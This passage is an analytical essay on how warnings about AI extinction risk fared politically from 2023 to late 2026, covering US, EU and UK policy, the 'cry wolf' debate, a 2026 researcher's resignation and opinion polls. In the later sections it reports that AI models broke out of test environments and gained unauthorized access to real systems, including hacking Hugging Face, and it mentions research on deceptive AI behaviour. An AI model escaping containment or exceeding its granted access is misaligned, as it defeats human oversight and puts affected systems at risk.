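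When Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, explained the president's interest in AI to the Associated Press, he mentioned voice-cloning software and fake images of Biden and his dog. He added that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. If Reed was right, the film added to the president's concern seven months after reporters at the White House had laughed at a real warning. Still, the reporting rule for the largest models is close to what the people who feared extinction had wanted, and it is hard to trace to concerns about fake images or cloned voices.

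Vice President Kamala Harris tried to widen the meaning of the word "existential". In London on November 1, she asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an older person. The same day, she announced an American AI Safety Institute. Officials evidently wanted something to bring to Bletchley, so the extinction statement may have influenced American policy partly through the British summit. Neither Biden's order nor the institute needed a vote in Congress, so both were quick to create and easy to undo. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

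Congress held hearings but passed no major AI law in 2023. When Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of a more familiar concern, the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

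The European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI law regulated particular uses of AI, so it did little to cover models that can be used in thousands of ways. The EU's member governments had been working on that gap for about a year when they agreed on a position in December 2022 that included provisions for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for such provisions since 2021, with none of the publicity it later got for the pause letter.

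Twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the law, replied directly to that letter in April 2023. They wrote that they found some of its statements too alarmist but agreed with its core message. They promised rules designed for very powerful models and called for a global summit. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the parliament and used it to argue for an international panel of AI experts.

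In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own young AI companies. The compromise reached in December requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law's preamble mentions the danger of losing control of a model whose behavior does not match human intentions.

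ChatGPT alone would probably have forced lawmakers to cover general-purpose models, since an AI law that left out the best-known AI product would have looked absurd. The extra duties for the most capable models owe more to the people who feared losing control of such models. But the institute's lobbyists had been making that case in Brussels for two years before the headlines, and their work may have mattered as much as the letter.

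## The retreat of 2024 to early 2026: was it a loss of credibility?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had welcomed some of the publicity in 2012, but in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, he warned fellow researchers that their campaign might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. Scientists, executives and politicians were already staking their reputations on the danger. If the next five years brought only benefits and familiar harms, he expected people to say in 2028, "Remember when everyone agreed AI was going to make us all extinct?" He thought political leaders would then be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute.

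Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the campaign had been a mistake. He wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive. He also wanted them to work with the researchers who study present harms, and he thought those researchers would quite likely look right in five years. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the real danger was decades off, so people would expect more to come and would not see the warnings as false alarms. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader was less hopeful and thought that systems that helped people every day would make the danger look imaginary.

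Political support weakened much sooner than 2028. Between September 2024 and June 2025, California's governor vetoed a major AI safety bill, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their new institutes. Failed or exaggerated warnings might explain this, but so might the AI industry's heavy lobbying, the changes of government in both countries, and officials' fear of falling behind China.

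### The OpenAI board and the safety donors

The people giving the warnings had begun to attract suspicion before any of these decisions. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that provided most of the Center for AI Safety's budget, was also funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The next month, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many people in the industry concluded that the fear of AI had nearly destroyed its best-known company. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. His temporary replacement said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, but many people went on blaming the fear of AI.

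Both stories let opponents complain that a small, wealthy group was steering policy, but neither showed that the warnings were wrong. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, was still making that complaint two years later, when he blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. By then AI companies and investors were also spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

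### The California veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for serious harm. Fifteen months after the extinction statement, the group behind it still had enough policy credibility to get a bill on catastrophic risk through both houses.

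Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

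The governor complained that the bill covered too few models, which suggests he did not think the alarm was exaggerated. Some other Democrats did find the bill too speculative. Representative Zoe Lofgren, for example, wrote that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her objection was that the evidence for those risks was weak, not that earlier warnings had failed.

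Lobbying is the best-supported explanation for the veto. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Newsom began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A change of governor can't explain the veto, because there wasn't one. Newsom did not mention China, although Michigan Public (2024) connected the veto with Silicon Valley's position in the global AI race. Nobody has shown that the companies changed his mind. A year later to the day, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is consistent with Newsom having accepted the warning but wanting a less demanding response to it.

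### Washington and Paris

The change of government almost entirely explains the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They did not say there that warnings about AI had been a false alarm. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of the election, though, because the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had endorsed Trump partly because of technology policy.

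Three weeks later, the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit the previous spring, before Trump's election, and President Macron used it to announce large investments in French AI. So the move away from safety was not only American. Vice President JD Vance made it explicit in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), telling delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He thought such conferences were often "too risk averse", and argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. His best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", appears in *The Spectator*'s *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

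Vance was dismissing the whole subject, which is certainly a loss of policy credibility with one administration. But he mentioned no warning that had turned out to be false. He objected to regulation, censorship and European treatment of American companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the summit as exposing a three-way rift over AI between the US, Europe and China. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, so fear of losing the race was unusually strong. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety.

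The race with China can stop a government from acting on a warning that it believes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the danger is real. But in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, and he favored denying them advanced chips to gain a few years. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, an argument that implies frightening people is harmful even when the danger is real.

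### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the Paris summit. It also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which it said lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Officials added that the text did not adequately address national security.

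On February 14, 2025, days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. *Computing* took the new name to mean that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" and focus on cybersecurity and crime.

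The rest of the speech does not support that reading. Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He cited Yoshua Bengio's international report on dangers from the models themselves, and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who had called for a slowdown in 2023, still chaired the institute. It dropped two subjects that annoyed Washington, bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) later told Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks to security.

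Kyle rejected the label people had attached to the warnings but kept most of their content. The word "doomsayers" had evidently become embarrassing for a minister who wanted to talk about growth, perhaps partly because of years of sensational coverage. The content was still credible enough for him to repeat it to an audience of defense officials.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reason, that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long, and does not cite failed predictions. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it would also defend American companies against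 foreign regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also expected testing and guidance to continue. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". Lobbyists have reason to flatter an agency they hope to influence, but CAISI's list of duties mostly supports MacKenzie's description.

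### Had anyone cried wolf?

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said people had once feared that everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

The following month, an advocate of AI safety examined both charges and found little support for the historical one. Victorians had worried that jolting trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers had feared overhead wires after one killed a repairman, but neither group seems to have expected the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole. Physicists were nearly unanimous in reassuring the public then, but there is no such consensus about AI.

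The advocate then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. The pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* contained no dates for a catastrophe. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast could not be proved wrong before 2043. Critics brought up GPT-2, but OpenAI had worried that people would misuse it, not that it would cause extinction.

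Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with the person asking, so the search could easily have missed something. It did find some overreach. A 2023 report from The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and treated them as possible threats to human existence. Meta had already released a model above that level. A small protest group had reportedly gone further, demanding that developers delete all such models. These were proposed rules, not forecasts, but someone who remembers being told that a now-obsolete model might be an existential threat will not care much about the difference. The advocate also accepted that it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf if no AI able to overpower humanity had appeared within ten years at most.

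Officials in Washington eventually began to use past alarm as an argument. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote in an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but five American companies kept overtaking one another instead. That winter another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that "timelines keep expanding", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*.

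Sacks had a point about competition, since some versions of the intelligence explosion do involve one runaway leader. But he named no forecast whose date had passed, and no AI system had yet taken over the work of improving itself, so the prediction remained untested. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted that he also admitted the situation could change. By January 2026, Amodei reported that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and was substantially speeding up its research. Krishnan's remark became outdated even sooner, since expert forecasts had lengthened during 2025 but shortened sharply in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

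Sacks made his argument seven months after Trump revoked the order, six months after Paris and two months after Lutnick renamed the institute. He may have believed it all along, but in public it served to defend decisions that the administration had already justified in other ways. The think tank Brookings, in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), found that policymakers tended to dismiss the fears as "overblown and speculative". That fits officials who had never been convinced at least as well as officials who felt misled.

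Meanwhile, some advocates were making predictions that could soon be proven wrong. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described AI becoming all-powerful by 2027 and then wiping out humanity. That November, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he had always thought a later date more likely. People will remember the date in the title more easily than this qualification. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) quotes Max Tegmark saying that "we’re two years away from something we could lose control over", a period that ends in the summer of 2027.

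Vaguer warnings drew the opposite complaint, that nobody could test them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this criticism of the case presented by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics run a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. Their objection is still serious, because an undated warning gives officials no track record to check.

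### Second thoughts among the worried

Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, blamed part of the retreat on his own side. He wrote in his essay that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He didn't name anyone. In the debate over crying wolf, though, a researcher who had helped write a study of deceptive behavior in AI complained that a popular account had made it sound as though a model had tried to escape in the real world. Another reader looked up the post and thought it was close to a direct quotation.

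Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more pessimistic than Amodei, rejected this explanation in his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He mainly blamed a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also blamed the passage of time, because people acted as if not having died yet meant that the danger was overblown, a cry-wolf effect that occurred without any failed forecast. But he conceded that the pause letter "was a mistake" and that several proposed laws had set their thresholds too low, and said he had thought so at the time.

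Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measured anything, and each has an interest in his own account. Amodei sells AI and presents himself as the sensible middle, while Mowshowitz wants people to speak more bluntly. But Amodei also wrote that even the simplest rules had trouble overcoming "literally trillions of dollars per year", so the two agree more than their quarrel suggests. In *GPT2 five years on*, published in 2024, Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark advised advocates to push a few ideas that would be good in any future instead of betting on "a very confident risk model".

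The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the damage went beyond credibility. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that exaggerated talk of approaching superintelligence had made governments want the technology for themselves, even for war. He also feared that, as with the boy who cried wolf, people would ignore warnings when truly general AI arrives. His claim about governments is hard to test because they have plenty of other reasons to want powerful AI.

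### What the retreat left standing

Most of what governments had built in 2023 outlasted the change in mood, apart from Biden's order. Kyle could still describe the British institute's staff as the largest government team in the world working on AI's abilities and risks. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in August the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. New York passed its own safety law, the RAISE Act, in the same year as SB 53. Both laws are modest, and according to Amodei they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

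Attention did not return to its old level either. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023, but this time the signers also included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 100,000 other people. A bestseller and a petition are weak evidence of what officials believed. According to Fortune (2026), in an article about the wave of September 2026, politicians had mostly avoided talk of extinction until then.

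The Trump administration had already begun to change its approach that spring. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find flaws in software, the administration assigned CAISI to review new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* likened the mood to "a mild panic". Officials were reacting to what a model could do rather than to old forecasts, but they turned to the former AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick had renamed less than a year earlier.

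## The September 2026 wave: were earlier warnings remembered for or against?

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

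Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on researchers, though he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

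Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said within days that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

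By then the public had heard versions of this warning for over a decade. If the earlier waves had left people unwilling to believe it, Coxon should have met widespread disbelief. This is an imperfect test, because few people outside his field had heard of him or had any past alarms of his to hold against him, and nobody can know how people would have reacted without the earlier waves. But people who remembered the earlier warnings could cite them to support or dismiss him.

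### From 1 million views to 169 million

Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The count had passed 150 million by September 10 and was 169 million on September 13. These figures count views, and X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people was probably much lower.

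Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million views in two days. The blogger's estimate that Coxon had 28 times Leike's audience matches Lichtenberg's figure for Leike, though both may come from the same source. The figure for Sharma is harder to confirm. Even a large error in any of these numbers would not close the gap between Coxon and the other two.

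Gizmodo's editors were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what they called "not-at-all breaking news", and noted that Coxon himself had not claimed to reveal any secrets. They remembered the earlier warnings well and thought these made the story less new, which doesn't mean they thought it less true.

### Ted Cruz remembers Elon Musk's estimate

The clearest case of a politician using an old warning to support a new one came the next day. A host of the daytime television show *The View* asked Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, what Congress would do about the danger. Cruz called Coxon's comments "highly disturbing". He recalled that Elon Musk had once told him on his podcast that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Cruz said his reaction was "Holy crap"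 and called the risk "scary as hell".

But Musk's estimate does not seem to have changed what Cruz did. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* dates the podcast to March 2025 and adds that Musk had predicted an 80 percent chance of "extreme prosperity for all". By that June, Cruz was leading the effort to stop states from regulating AI, as The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported. Under President Biden, he had asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign groups that lobbied on AI, naming a British nonprofit that studies how to govern it. Two weeks after appearing on *The View*, he complained about "rent-seeking by giant companies" seeking government protection from competition.

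Cruz evidently found the warning frightening and memorable, and he used it on television. But it gained little policy credibility with him, at least judging by what he was willing to vote for. Still, the Overton window appears to have widened. In March 2023, a reporter's question about human extinction drew laughter in the White House briefing room, while in 2026 a senior Republican senator could discuss the subject on daytime television without being laughed at.

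Journalists used earlier warnings in the same way. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) answered that some of the most influential people in AI had said similar things for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These earlier statements count against the suspicion that Hubinger made up his fears for the occasion, but several people repeating a number does not make it accurate, especially when they have read the same arguments.

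Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he pointed out that even AI's developers admit it could endanger humanity. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. By September 11, Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) was reporting growing alarm among both Democrats and Republicans.

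### The critics' case

The critics mostly questioned the warners' motives. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, so people had reason to ask who gained from the attention. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (September 23, 2026), several Republican senators treated the warnings as a business tactic. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies often asked him for regulation because they wanted less competition. He also thought people with families should not be building something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down, but he wanted engineers to concentrate on safety.

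On September 14 the conservative host Will Cain devoted part of his show to the same suspicion. Fox News Radio's *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?* (2026) asked whether the insiders knew something the public did not, or whether this was "simply a coordinated effort to consolidate control".

Andrew Ng made this charge against the big technology companies in 2023, and it fits some of the people involved better than others. Coxon had quit and said he was leaving the industry, so he had little to gain from new rules that protected his former employers. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to raise its share price. The suspicion is more reasonable for executives who call for regulation while continuing to build AI.

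Other critics wanted evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific instances of negligence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, agreed that he had offered no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. She thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. This criticism is fair and resembles the complaint that the 2023 extinction statement gave ministers no guidance. Hubinger's reply partly answered this criticism because it was a specific admission from the person in charge of the work.

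None of these critics mentioned a past prediction that had failed. Forlini came closest, opening with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", but she was describing how tired the public must feel, and she went on to call this the first AI warning to have truly gone mainstream. Sacks had pointed to failed predictions in 2025, but the senators who dismissed Coxon a year later talked about money instead.

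The wave may have given future critics better material. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline on Forlini's article in Fortune turned this into a claim by Coxon himself that AI "could kill us all by 2030". If 2030 passes safely, many people will remember the year and forget the "could". Hubinger's probability of "more than 10 percent" is harder to refute, but it is also easy to lose in retelling. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that in 2028 people would mock the warnings of 2023, and that year has not come yet either.

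### What the polls found

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023, during the previous wave, to 61 percent in 2026. Among conservatives, the share went from 45 to 44 percent.

Concern rose by 19 points among liberals, whereas a cry-wolf effect should have reduced it. Among conservatives it fell by only one point, even though Republican leaders spent part of those three years revoking AI rules and mocking "doomers". Liberals and conservatives had been almost equally concerned, but a 17-point gap opened between them, much as one did over climate change. Liberals may have become more worried because they distrusted an administration close to the AI industry, not because they had thought more about extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial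 Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* points to a similar change in party attitudes. In late 2024, when Biden was still president, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest.

Another YouGov poll, taken from September 18 to 21, also found a partisan gap. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

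Other polls found widespread worry soon after the posts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that in mid-September, about two-thirds of Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

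Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording makes it easy to agree, because someone only mildly worried about the possibility can answer "somewhat concerned". When people had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents harming it on their own.

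None of these figures shows that Coxon changed many minds, because a single poll taken afterwards cannot measure a change. Quinnipiac had asked one of its questions before. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March, which was up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). On this question, at least, the rise came before the wave. But someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about daily life. Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, the month before Coxon resigned.

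Coxon therefore seems to have reached an audience that was already uneasy. The wave probably raised the salience of extinction more than it changed people's general opinion of AI, as Krosnick and colleagues would have expected from their study of the Kyoto debate.

The public was worried but did not trust the companies that gave some of the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can believe a product is dangerous without trusting the executive who says so, and their distrust may be a reason to want someone else to check it.

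### Why September and not July?

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, the letter did not produce anything like the same immediate response from both parties.

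One explanation is that AI had become more capable. Axios mentions AI's leaps over the past year in working alone, breaking into computers and speeding up AI research. Another is that people had seen something go wrong. That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody died, but this was a focusing event, and Forlini thought it gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue.

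Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger at AI data centers. Three separate trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. A later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and YouGov, at least 71 percent opposed having a data center nearby, a higher share than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction.

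This could explain why Sharma's resignation in February made so little impression, because opinion was only starting to turn then. But people can oppose a data center because of its electricity use without thinking about extinction. The security incidents fit the timing equally well, since they too came between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's.

These explanations fit the July letter less well. Models were nearly as capable in July as in September, data centers were already unpopular, and the letter followed OpenAI's report that its models had escaped. Those conditions may have been necessary, but they were evidently not enough. The wording also differed, and "deliberately pacing" development sounds less alarming than "gambling with our lives." Coxon had also given up his job, and Hubinger's reply gave reporters a second story within hours. Fortune (2026) pointed out that dramatic resignations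 were common in the AI industry, but that it was unusual for current employees to confirm the claims.

Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg suggests an availability cascade. A post sometimes becomes widely seen because a website's algorithm promoted it or a few popular accounts shared it early, while a nearly identical post does not. If that happened here, the size of the audience is weak evidence of how good the warning was or how much people had trusted earlier ones.

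The earlier waves may still have made a cascade easier to start. Reporters had Hinton's and Musk's estimates ready to quote, and Cruz had a story to tell. But nobody has measured whether people who remembered the warnings of 2023 were more likely to believe Coxon, so the wave shows only that earlier alarm did not prevent such a warning from getting attention.

### What governments had done by December

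Some of the political response had begun before Coxon posted anything. Hours before the resignation, *Time* published *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which described bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. The posts could have helped those bills but did not cause them.

More than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, which the Labour member Alex Sobel had introduced. On September 15, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government had replied that a ban was not the right approach. A day later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. The invitation, which came within eight days of his resignation,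 is a real sign of policy credibility. But Sagan also received many such invitations, and they did not change American nuclear plans.

President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, but the public had different priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on October 8 that about eight in ten American adults in a poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but these answers suggest that most Americans could worry about both.

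In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few people thought either party was better on the issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although any bill would still need Trump's signature.

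It is unclear whether attention was already falling by December, because nobody seems to have published a count of the autumn's coverage. The subject was still on the air on November 23, when Will Cain, whose show had asked in September whether the insiders were lying, discussed new warnings from executives at Meta and Anthropic. According to Fox News Radio's *The Man Building Our AI Future Just Said Something Terrifying* (2026), he now believed that people were "willingly sleepwalking into The Matrix". A few examples like this are consistent with either fading or growing attention.

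A week later Burnham told a House of Commons committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Peter Kyle, from the same party, had given a similar warning in February 2025 while rejecting the "doomsayers". Burnham emphasized the warning, but agreeing to the principle would commit countries to much less than the ban his colleagues had asked for.

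## What studies of false alarms and alarming messages find

A case history cannot show how earlier warnings affected later statements, because it follows only one course of events, and other things, such as the technology or the party in power, also changed in every wave. Andy Burnham might have spoken of a "dangerous tipping point" in 2026 even if nobody had mentioned extinction in 2012, 2014 or 2023, or the earlier warnings might have made him slower to say it.

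Researchers can get around this problem by assigning messages to people at random, as in the climate experiments, or by comparing many real warnings and looking for a pattern. But most experiments last only a few minutes, and in the comparisons, places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways nobody has measured.

### Tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to measure where warnings are frequent and soon prove right or wrong, as American tornado warnings do. Each one covers a particular area for a short time, and most people there are supposed to take shelter at once. About three in four are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

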